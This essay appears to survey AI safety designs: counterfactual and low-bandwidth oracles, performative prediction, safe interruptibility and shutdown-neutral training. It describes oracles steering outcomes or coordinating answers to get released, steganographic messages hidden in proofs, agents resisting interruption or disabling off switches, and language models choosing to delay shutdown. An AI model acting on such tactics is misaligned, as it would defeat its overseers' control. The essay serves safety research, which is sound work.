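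A published forecast p comes true only if p = 0.7u + 0.6p, so p = 1.75u. The company that would have made 6 gets a forecast of 10.5 and makes 10.5. This forecast is correct, but it raises the profit by 75 percent, whereas the oracle's answer of 6 raises it by 30 percent. E(F | the answer is read) therefore depends on which answer people read. It is 7.8 if they read "6" and 10.5 if they read "10.5".

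The figure of 19.1 depends on the percentages that Armstrong and O'Rourke chose. If the profit were 70 percent of u plus 40 percent of the forecast, the lasting error would be 2.1. With 70 and 30 percent, it would be zero, even though the forecast would still affect the profit.

An investor also loses less than the squared error suggests. Suppose the investor can buy each company's profit in advance for 10. Without any forecast, the best choice is to buy them all, which gains an average of 6.25 per company. Knowing the published profits exactly would add 1.68 per company, and taking the oracle's answers at face value adds 1.60, or 95 percent as much. The investor wrongly passes up only the two companies with forecasts of 8 and 9, which go on to make 10.4 and 11.7. At a price of 20, the investor misjudges four companies and loses 17 percent of what exact knowledge would add.

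An investor who knows that published profits run 30 percent above the forecasts can correct for it and lose nothing. The service can get that figure by comparing hidden forecasts with published ones. Other forecasters would find this hard to measure. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, finds that separating the effect of market prices on events from that of other news takes natural experiments, or statistical methods that researchers don't yet have. It treats this as the central difficulty in the field.

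The correction works only if it stays private. If the service publishes 1.3u instead of u, the profit becomes 1.48u and the forecast is too low again.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, suggest changing the imagined world instead, so that the oracle predicts what happens when people see a simpler system's forecast. Suppose the simple forecast is last year's profit, which equals u. On scored occasions the company then makes 1.3u, so the oracle learns to answer 1.3u. When people read that answer, the profit is 1.48u, and the mean squared error falls from 19.1 to 6.9. Customers whose oracle forecast is hidden could also read the simple one. The oracle must have no influence over the simpler system, or it could use that system to manipulate the outcome.

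Rubi and Johannes also consider predictions about a world in which nobody can build an oracle. These would leave fewer opportunities for manipulation, but such a world is so unlike the real one that the predictions would be of limited use.

### Which questions lose value

For many questions, the counterfactual design doesn't reduce accuracy, because the answer can't affect the outcome. Reading a prediction of an eclipse, for example, doesn't change its date. The same is roughly true of a forecast that few people see. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a traffic service with millions of drivers can shape traffic far more than a smaller one can. A counterfactual oracle's answers may therefore become less accurate as it gains customers, which is a problem for a commercial product.

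For other questions, the answer shifts the outcome, and the loss is partial and depends on whether the shift changes the best decision. In the 26-company experiment, the company with the highest forecast also has the highest profit after publication, so someone who only wants to know which company will do best loses nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

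Finally, some answers prompt action that completely changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. In the paper's simplified version, policymakers act if the forecast puts the chance of many cases above one half, and acting always works. No published forecast can then be correct, because a high forecast leads to few cases and a low one leads to many.

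In this case, the policymakers want the prediction about a world in which nobody read it, even though it could hardly be a less accurate forecast of what happens after they read it. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the general point that people who ask an oracle to identify risks want predictions that lead them to prevent what was predicted.

Suppose an epidemic has a 10 percent chance of arriving. It would cost 10 billion if unchecked, and distancing would prevent it for 2 billion. Without a forecast, the government does nothing, at an expected cost of 1 billion. With an oracle that can predict whether the epidemic will come, the government imposes distancing only when warned, at an average cost of 0.2 billion. The forecast is therefore worth 0.8 billion, and a prediction about a world in which nobody read it provides all of that value.

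This works because the government would do nothing without a forecast. If the epidemic had a 30 percent chance of arriving, the government would impose distancing even without one, since 2 billion is less than an expected 3 billion. Every erasure episode would then have distancing and no epidemic, so an accurate oracle would always predict few cases. The oracle predicts what happens if nobody reads its answer, and here that includes the distancing. A government that found the forecast reassuring and lifted the distancing would raise its expected cost from 2 billion to 3 billion.

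### Asking about each action separately

It is better to predict how many cases there would be with distancing and how many without it. Boeken and colleagues show that such a conditional forecast has a single correct answer if the forecast affects the number of cases only through distancing. If it also frightens people into staying at home, the forecast again changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Climate scientists already make conditional forecasts when they project temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

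Conditional forecasts are harder to score because people take only one of the actions and never see the result of the other. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses an example in which one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. If the predictor is honest, the user picks the first action and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the user picks the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

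Hudson's remedy is to have two or more predictors compete, so that each gains only what the others lose. Steering the user toward a predictable action then helps all of them equally, so it improves none of their scores. In a toy environment, training on this competitive score made predictions more accurate and removed manipulation that the models had already learned. The method is a serious alternative to erasure because it also leaves every answer visible.

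Erasure also removes the reward for lying, because the user in an erasure episode chooses without reading the forecast. But, as with the untested medical treatment, the oracle can't learn the effects of an action that nobody takes when its answer is hidden. To train it on what happens without social distancing, a cautious government would occasionally have to let an epidemic spread unchecked, and few governments would agree to that.

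### Erasing answers only in the system's model

Holtman proposes a version of the counterfactual oracle that shows real users every answer. The system learns a model of the real world, then makes a copy of that model in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the copy and displays that answer to real users. This design avoids the drawbacks of withholding forecasts.

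Real users never see a blank screen, so the system has no record of how they react to one. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people got an answer to a different question, since that answer gave them as little information about the present question as a blank screen would. This seems reasonable for routine questions. Investors in a software company, for example, learn about as little from a forecast of wheat prices as from a blank screen. The method seems less safe for a pandemic forecast, because people who got no answer might commission a study or close the borders, and nobody can check this without real erasures.

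If a system can predict both with and without erasure, developers can also compare the two predictions to estimate how manipulative an answer could be, as Armstrong (2019) proposes in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*. For the company that would have made 6, they would compare 6 with the self-fulfilling 10.5. Getting the 10.5 requires asking for a self-fulfilling prediction, so a cautious developer would have a program make the comparison and keep that figure from readers.

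### Learning from published predictions

The main alternative is to publish every prediction and learn from the outcome. Economists long doubted that this could work. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public forecasts of the economy invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some public forecast will come true as long as the outcome responds to forecasts without sudden jumps, though they didn't show how to find that forecast.

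Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In the procedure they study, a developer publishes a model's predictions, records the outcomes, retrains the model on them and repeats. They call a model performatively stable if retraining no longer changes it.

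In the 26-company experiment, the first feedback-trained model might predict u, as the counterfactual oracle does. The companies then make 1.3u, so the retrained model predicts 1.3u. After that forecast they make 1.48u, which the next model predicts, and with further retraining the forecasts approach 1.75u. The mean squared error falls from 19.1 to 6.9, 2.5 and 0.9 over the first three rounds of retraining, and eventually to zero. The system's public forecasts become accurate without it ever having to hide an answer.

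Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if the loss function is well behaved and the predictions' influence is weak enough. Here, the influence is weak enough if adding 1 to the forecast adds less than 1 to the profit. If the 60 percent in the experiment were 110 percent, every round would raise the forecasts further, without limit.

Retraining can also make predictions alternate between high and low. In the simplified Covid example, if a model predicted many cases, policymakers would act, few cases would occur, and the retrained model would predict few. Policymakers would then do nothing, cases would rise, and the next model would predict many again. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss the same pattern and note that sudden jumps in outcomes as predictions change are common in practice. Schools in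 Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual chance jumps at the cutoff. Farina and Perdomo prove that a developer can still reach stability by choosing at random among the models from successive rounds. This holds however people respond, provided the learning method does nearly as well as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight.

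Stability can be worth very little, however. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which an event's chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 percent and one point below any higher forecast. A model that switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning the event happens about as often as it predicts. But its expected squared error is 0.25, no better than always predicting 50 percent. Always predicting 0 percent or always predicting 100 percent gives an error of only 0.01. Choosing the most accurate forecast therefore means choosing whether the event will happen, and both choices are equally accurate.

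### The steering that accuracy rewards

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a published prediction can become more accurate through learning, which fits it to the world as it is, or through steering, which changes the world to make it easier to predict. An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. With one choice of numbers, an event has a 70 percent chance if forecasts have no influence, and that chance rises by 2 points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50 percent.

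| Method | Forecast | Chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the hidden case | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrain until stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Minimise error after publication | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining reduces the error by about 3 percent and gives a forecast that matches the actual chance of the event. Minimising the error measured after publication reduces it by roughly another 2 percent, but the forecast then overstates the chance by nearly 7 percentage points. The exaggeration lowers the error because it makes the event more certain.

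The dishonesty also appears outside hand-picked examples. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* found an average distance of 0.10 between the forecast with the best expected score and the probabilities that resulted from it.

Ordinary retraining doesn't directly reward a model for steering outcomes, because each new model only has to fit outcomes that have already happened. Developers do reward steering when they select for accuracy after release, for instance by running two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often. Hudson adds that economic competition could select models in the same way, and that a model could learn to search for whichever prediction has the best expected score. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection.

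Even without a reward for steering, retraining can lead to very different outcomes. In a bank-run example from the same simulation paper, savers read a forecast of the chance of a run and decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once savers had read them. Under the example's formula, retraining moves a first forecast just below 60 percent down to 10, and one just above 60 percent up to 90. These two stable forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so measuring accuracy doesn't show whether retraining has led to a sound bank or one that will probably fail.

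A counterfactual oracle would report the chance of a run if nobody saw a forecast. Whatever that chance is, the same formula puts the oracle's answer within about 8 percentage points of the actual chance after publication. If the chance is 61 percent without a forecast, publishing the oracle's answer barely changes it, while repeated retraining from the same starting point raises it to 90 percent. The oracle's answer is slightly inaccurate but much less dangerous than the retrained forecast.

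Learning from published predictions also has a statistical drawback. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the training data make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them false, so the model looks better than it is. This could happen with an app if its existing users followed its advice and new users did the opposite.

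Neither method guarantees that an accurate forecast will do good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) considers patients who have historically received poor care. An accurate model predicts bad outcomes for them, doctors may then treat them less, and the outcomes confirm the prediction. A counterfactual oracle could make the same forecast, because these patients also do badly when nobody reads it. The harm would not improve the oracle's score, but doctors would still have to recognise that the patients needed better treatment.

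## Limits on the questions asked and the length of answers

A forecast of a company's profit suits a counterfactual oracle because the company later publishes its actual profit, which a program can compare with the oracle's hidden answer. Most requests to AI systems have no such figure to compare against. People can sometimes turn a request into a question that a program can score, but the new question may be less useful, and the scoring may take a lot of work.

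### What a counterfactual oracle can answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the oracle to fully specified questions. The person asking has to decide in advance which source the scorer will read, when it will read it and how it will turn the difference between the oracle's answer and the source's into a reward. That person can ask "What will Google's share price be a month from today?" but not "Is Google a good investment?", because no source will ever publish the answer to the second question.

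People can ask for more than a single number, such as which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. If the oracle names an outcome and gives it probability o, the score can be 2o − o² if the outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. When the oracle reports the true probability, its expected score is 0.36 for an outcome with a probability of 60 percent and 0.09 for one with a probability of 30 percent. Its expected score is therefore highest when it names the most likely outcome and reports that outcome's true probability. The scorer can also add up the scores of many such questions, so a counterfactual oracle's answer can be any length, provided that a program can score every part of it.

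The question "Will this medical treatment work?" needs a definition of "work", such as the share of 500 patients alive after a year, and a real trial in every erasure episode. Suppose a health service asks about 1,000 treatments with an erasure probability of 1 percent. It has to run about ten trials, some perhaps of treatments the oracle rated hopeless, since nobody knows what the hidden answers were. At 10 million dollars each, the trials add an average of 100,000 dollars to the cost of each question. The oracle also has to expect the trials to happen. One entrant in Armstrong's *Contest* worried that an oracle might not expect people to go to this trouble, and suggested running the experiments first and hiding the results from it.

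Each episode has a fixed length, and the oracle must receive its whole reward by the end, because an oracle that optimized for reward in later episodes could use its current answer to make future questions easier. A question that takes years to score therefore needs an episode that lasts years. Another contest entry asked which prison company would have the lowest reoffending rate over four years, and scoring the answer would have taken eight years.

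A counterfactual oracle can't hold a conversation, because it shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow people to start another oracle once the previous one has shut down, so a user could quote the last answer and ask for a change. But every round has its own chance of erasure, and if that chance is 1 percent, about 12 percent of 13-round exchanges would break off before the end.

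The rule against consulting a second oracle also stops the user from trying again. Rewording the question wouldn't help, since the new answer would reveal much the same information.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose its answer from a short approved list. People read every answer. The design's safety comes from how little the oracle can choose, which engineers measure in bits. A list of m answers has a capacity of

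log₂(m) bits

so a yes-or-no question allows 1 bit, a list of 32 answers allows 5, and a list of 1,024 allows 10.

Suppose one candidate answer in a million would lead people to release the oracle, and nobody can tell which. A list of 32 has about a 1 in 31,000 chance of containing such an answer. The chance is about 1 in 1,000 for a list of 1,024 and 63 percent for a list of a million. The answers can be long. A list could contain 32 plans of fifty pages each, but people would have to write and check them all.

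Because people see the answer, they can score it by their own judgement. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a funder backs the research project the oracle chooses and another picked at random, compares the two later, and rewards the oracle if its choice did better. The comparison can be entirely subjective, which a counterfactual oracle's automatic scorer doesn't allow. But a visible answer can be self-fulfilling. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

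They also give an example of a question too big for the list. People are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so it needs 10 bits. These people could number the answers from 0 to 1,023, write each number as ten binary digits, and ask Oracle A for the first five digits of the answer's number and Oracle B for the last five.

Suppose the correct answer is 300 (01001 01100 in binary), and that reading the answer 700 (10101 11100) would lead people to release both oracles. If nobody can check Oracle A's digits until Oracle B has answered, each oracle does best by giving its part of 700, because release brings the highest reward. Each part is harmless alone, but people produce the dangerous message when they combine the two.

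If people can check Oracle A's digits, they reward it and shut it down before they start Oracle B. Oracle A then gains nothing from a later release, so it gives the correct digits, 01001. Oracle B can now choose only among answers 288 to 319, so it cannot give 700. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem in this case, but a small risk remains. If one of the 1,024 possible answers is dangerous, there is a 1 in 32 chance that it shares its first five digits with the correct one.

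People can check half an answer for some questions but not others. Technicians looking for one faulty component among 1,024 can test the block of 32 that Oracle A names before they ask Oracle B which component to replace. But if the question is which of 1,024 combinations opens a lock, they can't check the first half by itself, because the lock opens only with the full combination.

A contest entrant, sandfort, suggested avoiding the check by combining the two designs. In an erasure episode, people pick an answer from the list at random, act on it and score the result. The oracle gets that score if it gave the same answer, and nothing otherwise. Because it gets nothing for an answer that people read, they can run several of these oracles in sequence and combine their answers. But with 32 answers on the list and an erasure probability of 1 percent, the oracle would get a score for its own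 answer on only one question in 3,200. That may be enough for an oracle that is already capable, but it would be a very slow way to train one.

### What entrants found to ask

The contest tested how much useful work fits within these rules. Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes and, after seeing some entries, added a reminder to state each episode's length and how to calculate the outcome. One entrant had asked for the most likely reason that humanity has seen no aliens. Armstrong referred them to the reminder, since no episode of a reasonable length would answer the question.

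Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. The best ideas for the counterfactual oracle had it predict what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult task themselves. Wei Dai won with several of these. In one, the oracle predicts the most popular posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, during some future period. If an erasure happens, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the prediction resembles the posts that readers rated highest.

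This avoids the need for a numerical answer, and it could give readers next year's research today. But it ties the answer to human ability. An oracle that produced a brilliant proof would lose reward if the researchers would have written something more ordinary. Another entrant wanted an oracle to predict how a citizens' assembly would vote after months of deliberation, and conceded that this "doesn't give us anything superhuman". The program that measures similarity also becomes a weak point, because it is much easier to fool than a subtraction. Wei Dai warned that the oracle might learn to fool it.

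People also have to do the work in every erasure episode. If a report takes a team six months and costs $500,000, an erasure probability of 1 percent adds an average of $5,000 per question. That is cheap for an oracle that already predicts well, but an oracle that needed 1,000 scored reports to learn would require $500 million of human work. Raters in feedback training only have to compare finished responses.

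In Evan Hubinger's entry, a person answers a hard question by asking the oracle simpler ones, and the oracle learns to predict the person's final answer. To remove any chance of manipulation, Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when all the simpler answers were hidden too. Wei Dai objected that people would then have to work through every simpler question by hand. If each question leads to ten others, four levels contain 11,110 questions.

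The prize for the low-bandwidth oracle went jointly to two entries. In the one on criticising plans, people list possible objections to a plan for building safe AI, and the oracle picks the one most worth thinking about. They then spend equal time on that objection and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. If the list has 32 objections, the oracle's answer fits within 5 bits.

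The other winning entry, from Wei Dai, asks where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The answer is a location on Earth plus a kind of place to search, such as a basement or a browser history. If the location has to be accurate to within 100 metres, the land surface alone has about 15 billion possibilities, or 34 bits, and eight kinds of place add 3 more bits. The total is over seven times the capacity in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example. The entry shows that a very short answer can be valuable, but also that the list of possible answers may be far too long for anyone to inspect.

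### How much of today's use would fit

Nobody has measured how much of the market for AI assistants these restrictions would rule out, but usage data allow a rough estimate. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. Programming made up 4.2 percent of messages, mathematical calculation 3 percent and data analysis 0.4 percent. By July 2025, these technical uses had fallen to about 5 percent, while practical guidance made up 29 percent, and writing and information-seeking 24 percent each.

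An example from their paper shows which of these a machine could score. If a runner asks for the Boston Marathon qualifying times, a program could compare the answer with the published table, but if the runner asks for a training plan suited to their fitness and goals, no table contains the right one.

Figures for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, show more technical work. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai. In a June report that classified conversations by what they produced, Anthropic (2026) put code and technical work at about a sixth. Explanations and other conversational outputs made up about a third, as did documents and other written work.

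The task must also take only one request. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, users gave Claude a task and took the result without further exchange in 32 percent of conversations in late 2025, down from 39 percent a few months earlier. The estimates below assume that this share holds for every product and every kind of task, which is a strong assumption.

| Use that a machine might be able to check | Share of all use | Estimated share that is also one-shot |
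|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, technical help only | 5% | 2% |
| ChatGPT, technical help and information-seeking | 29% | 9% |
| Claude, conversations that produce code or technical work | 17% | 5% |
| Claude, all computer and mathematical tasks | 35% | 11% |

On this estimate, a counterfactual oracle could take over somewhere between 2 and 11 percent of chatbot use without extra human work. The rest is conversation, drafting, advice and work in several steps. The true share could be higher, because one-shot use may be more common on ChatGPT than on Claude. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes chatbot interactions as "often short and self-contained". Even if every exchange were one-shot, the share could not exceed the figures in the middle column, which are high estimates because many questions about facts have no published table to check against. The mix of uses hasn't changed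 much since 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT.

With the contest's method, an oracle could still do some of the drafting. It could predict the email that a user would write without help, and the user would write the email only in an erasure episode. If writing it takes ten minutes and the erasure probability is 1 percent, the user spends an average of six seconds per email. But a user who asks for help usually wants a better email than their own. To provide one, the service would have to employ good writers to stand by for the erasures, and they would need to know what the user wanted to say.

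Many users discover what they want only by seeing a draft. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, its tool for long delegated tasks, had a single human prompt. People may therefore need less conversation as systems improve, though there is still no correct answer to check a blog post against, even when it comes from a single prompt.

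### Work that a program can check

Counting messages may underrate the tasks that survive. A proof or a working program can be worth more than a thousand recipes, and demand for checkable work has grown quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating software and office work, and described software as "comparatively easy to verify". The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. By June, Codex produced 63.3 percent of the text that organisations' accounts generated across Codex and ChatGPT, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. For individual accounts the figure was 16.5 percent. The tasks have grown too. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of individual Codex users made a request that would take an experienced person at least eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6 percent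 did. (OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out Codex and business accounts, so estimates based on consumer ChatGPT use miss all of this.)

Automatic checking also saves people's time, which is now scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. That makes output a program can check more valuable to them than output they have to read.

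These figures justify a higher estimate for businesses, but it is hard to say how much higher. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) puts knowledge workers, who use Codex mainly for work such as reports and spreadsheets, at about 20 percent of its users. If the other 80 percent produce 80 percent of organisations' Codex output, software work accounts for about half of all the text those organisations generate. That is an upper limit on the share that tests can check, because software work includes explanations of existing code and other output that no test covers. The limit may also fall, since the number of knowledge workers is growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

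Even software work that can be checked rarely fits an oracle's format. Codex inspects files, runs commands and makes changes as it goes, while an oracle can only answer. An oracle could write a correction to a program from a fixed description, and a scorer could run the tests. But Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, which suggests that users start with a large task and then ask for refinements.

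Proofs fit the format better, since a program can check a complete proof without any conversation, but they are too long for a low-bandwidth oracle. When a contest entrant assumed that a valid formal proof could not contain a hidden message, Armstrong replied that it was easy to hide one by adding unnecessary steps. The order of steps can also carry information. If a proof has ten pairs of steps that can each go in either order, the oracle can send 10 bits by choosing among the 1,024 valid versions. Another entrant proposed accepting only the shortest proof, but somebody would then have to prove that no shorter one exists.

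A counterfactual oracle has no such limit on length, so it could compete on proofs and tested code. But it would add little safety there, because readers can't affect the checker's verdict, and a feedback-trained rival can learn from the same checker without hiding anything. Hiding answers would matter more where the score depends on what users do afterwards, as when Cursor rewards its model for edits that stay in users' code. But users can't keep or delete an edit they never saw, so an erasure episode would produce nothing to score.

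## Agents that disregard the chance of being interrupted

A coding agent changes files as it works, so its developers can't hide its output the way they would hide an oracle's answer. They can stop it if it starts to do damage. But stopping an agent usually lowers its reward, so an agent that learns from reward may learn to avoid being stopped.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person switches it off and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner cares more about the boxes outside. Other agents might learn to disable the off switch.

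Indifference designs remove this effect. The developer either gives the agent reward to replace what it loses when interrupted or corrects its learning to exclude interruptions.

### Paying the agent for interruptions

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, consider an agent that should maximise one reward, R, until time t and a different one, R′, afterwards. R might reward deliveries and R′ might reward standing still. Just after the change, the agent gets a compensating reward

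C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

where h is the history so far. V*(R, h) is the most the agent could have expected from R without the change, and V(R′, π, h) is what it now expects from R′ under π, its actual rule for choosing actions.

If the agent could have expected a reward of 10 from its deliveries and now expects 2 from standing still, it receives a compensating reward of 8. Its expected total is then 10, the same as without the change. The R′ terms always cancel like this, so the agent does best by planning for R alone until time t and then maximising R′.

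A simpler method is to give the agent the same fixed reward whenever it is interrupted. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent will then act as if interruptions were impossible, provided its actions can't affect their probability. The counterfactual oracle works this way, with a reward of zero whenever people read its answer. An agent that can choose where to go may be able to avoid interruptions, so it needs compensation that matches what it loses from them.

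The compensation also has to be accurate. If the developer gives the agent 10 when it has lost only 8, the agent gains 2 from every interruption and has a reason to cause them. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem by assuming that the agent knows the true probabilities of everything that might happen.

In the main example, a robot hands out wristbands at a concert to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Without compensation, it does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.5 for honest screening. The compensating reward makes it screen honestly. Its reward halves, but about two thirds of the lost sales would have been to underage visitors. A fall in an agent's reward can therefore overstate what its owner loses.

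### Learning as if nobody had intervened

A developer can also correct how the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover, during which the agent follows a different policy, such as stopping all movement. They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to choose the actions that would be best without them.

They compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a running estimate of the reward that each action will lead to. After an action that earns r and leads to a new situation s′, they move the estimate toward

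Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where γ discounts later rewards, the maximum is over all the actions available in s′, and a′ is the action the agent actually takes there. Suppose carrying on from s′ is worth 10, stopping is worth 0 and a person forces the agent to stop 30 percent of the time. Without discounting, Q-learning arrives at 10, because it counts the best available action, while Sarsa arrives at 7, because it counts the forced stops.

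Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible. Sarsa is not, but it becomes so if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that this correction is a compensating reward.

The guarantee requires the stop button to fail sometimes while the agent is learning. If people always stop an agent at the same point, it never learns what happens after that point. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a failure rate of c/√n is enough for the guarantee to hold, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a situation and c is at most 1. With c = 1, one press in ten fails after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows the agent's exploration.

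The restriction on algorithms may be a bigger disadvantage. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could have the same guarantee. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that safe interruptibility doesn't work with policy-gradient methods, which make highly rewarded actions more likely. They cite an experiment in which Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown while A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients, so a developer who wanted this guarantee would have to give up the training methods that rivals use.

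### What the agent loses by ignoring interruptions

Suppose a delivery agent can take a short route worth 10, but people interrupt it there 30 percent of the time, and then it delivers nothing. A long route is always worth 8. The long route is better, because the short one is worth only 7 on average. An indifferent agent disregards the chance of interruption, so it compares 10 with 8 and takes the short route. On average, it achieves an eighth less than it could have.

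If the chance of interruption is p, the average loss is 10p − 2 once p exceeds 20 percent. Below that, the short route is better even with the risk of interruption, so the agent loses nothing by being indifferent. More generally, if an interruption wastes the trip but does no further harm, the loss is less than p times the value of the route the agent takes. With a 1 percent chance of interruption on a route worth 10, it is less than 0.1. A system that people rarely stop therefore loses little by being indifferent, and it loses nothing after release if the interruptions happened only in training.

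An indifferent agent also has no reason to find out whether an interruption is coming. An agent that could check would take the short route 70 percent of the time and the long route otherwise, for an average of 9.4. The best choice without checking is worth 8, so the information is worth 1.4. The indifferent agent wouldn't give up even 0.01 to check, since it would take the short route whatever the result. It averages 7, which is 2.4 less than an agent that can check without a penalty.

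The agent also has no reason to leave its work in good order in case it is interrupted. Suppose saving the work lowers the task's value by 0.2, and an interruption before saving destroys work worth 5. With a 30 percent chance of interruption, saving prevents an average loss of 1.5. But the agent doesn't save, because the compensating reward makes up for the lost 5. Its owner is therefore worse off by an average of 1.3 per task than if the agent had saved. Thornley and colleagues raise the related objection that an indifferent agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

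Orseau and Armstrong see the same difficulty with scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's pause at 2 a.m. every night, because the owner wants the agent to prepare for them. They think this case may need a completely different solution. A developer could reward regular saving directly, which in the example lowers the value of each task by 0.2 and is well worth it. The takeover policy could also save the work before stopping, unless the danger calls for an immediate halt. Both remedies cover only the preparations that the developer has thought of.

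### Agents trained to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley and colleagues take a different approach, which works with policy-gradient methods. They train an agent to have no preference about how long it runs before shutdown, but to do as well as possible in whatever time it has. They define "no preference" by behaviour, so an agent that can choose how long to run should choose at random.

They tested this in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. On one board, a run ends after 4 moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds another 4. The agent does best by collecting a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one. It plays the same board many times, and in run number i a coin of value c earns

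λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose eight of the first ten runs were long. The best coin then earns 0.73 in another long run and 1.37 in a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

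Thornley and colleagues score agents on two measures. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality measures how randomly the agent chooses that length. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses both equally often. Their agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and didn't need many more practice runs than ordinary agents to collect coins well.

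Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks on unfamiliar boards and to four language models. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of the language-model results, and reran those experiments. The table gives figures from the paper's October 2026 update, with ordinary training first and neutral training second.

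| System | Neutrality | Usefulness | Answers that pay to delay shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent, PPO | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 | not tested |
| Gridworld agent, A2C | 0.00 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.74 | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 1.000 → 0.995 | 87% → 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 1.000 → 0.998 | 98% → 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 0.999 → 0.990 | 86% → 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 0.999 → 0.993 | 94% → 75% |

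The neutral gridworld agents were more useful than ordinary ones on new boards, by 11 percent when trained with PPO and 17 percent with A2C, but the ordinary agents did better on the training boards. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the neutral agents from overfitting to the training boards. Ordinary agents might get the same benefit from another source of randomness, so this result doesn't establish that neutrality has a negative alignment tax.

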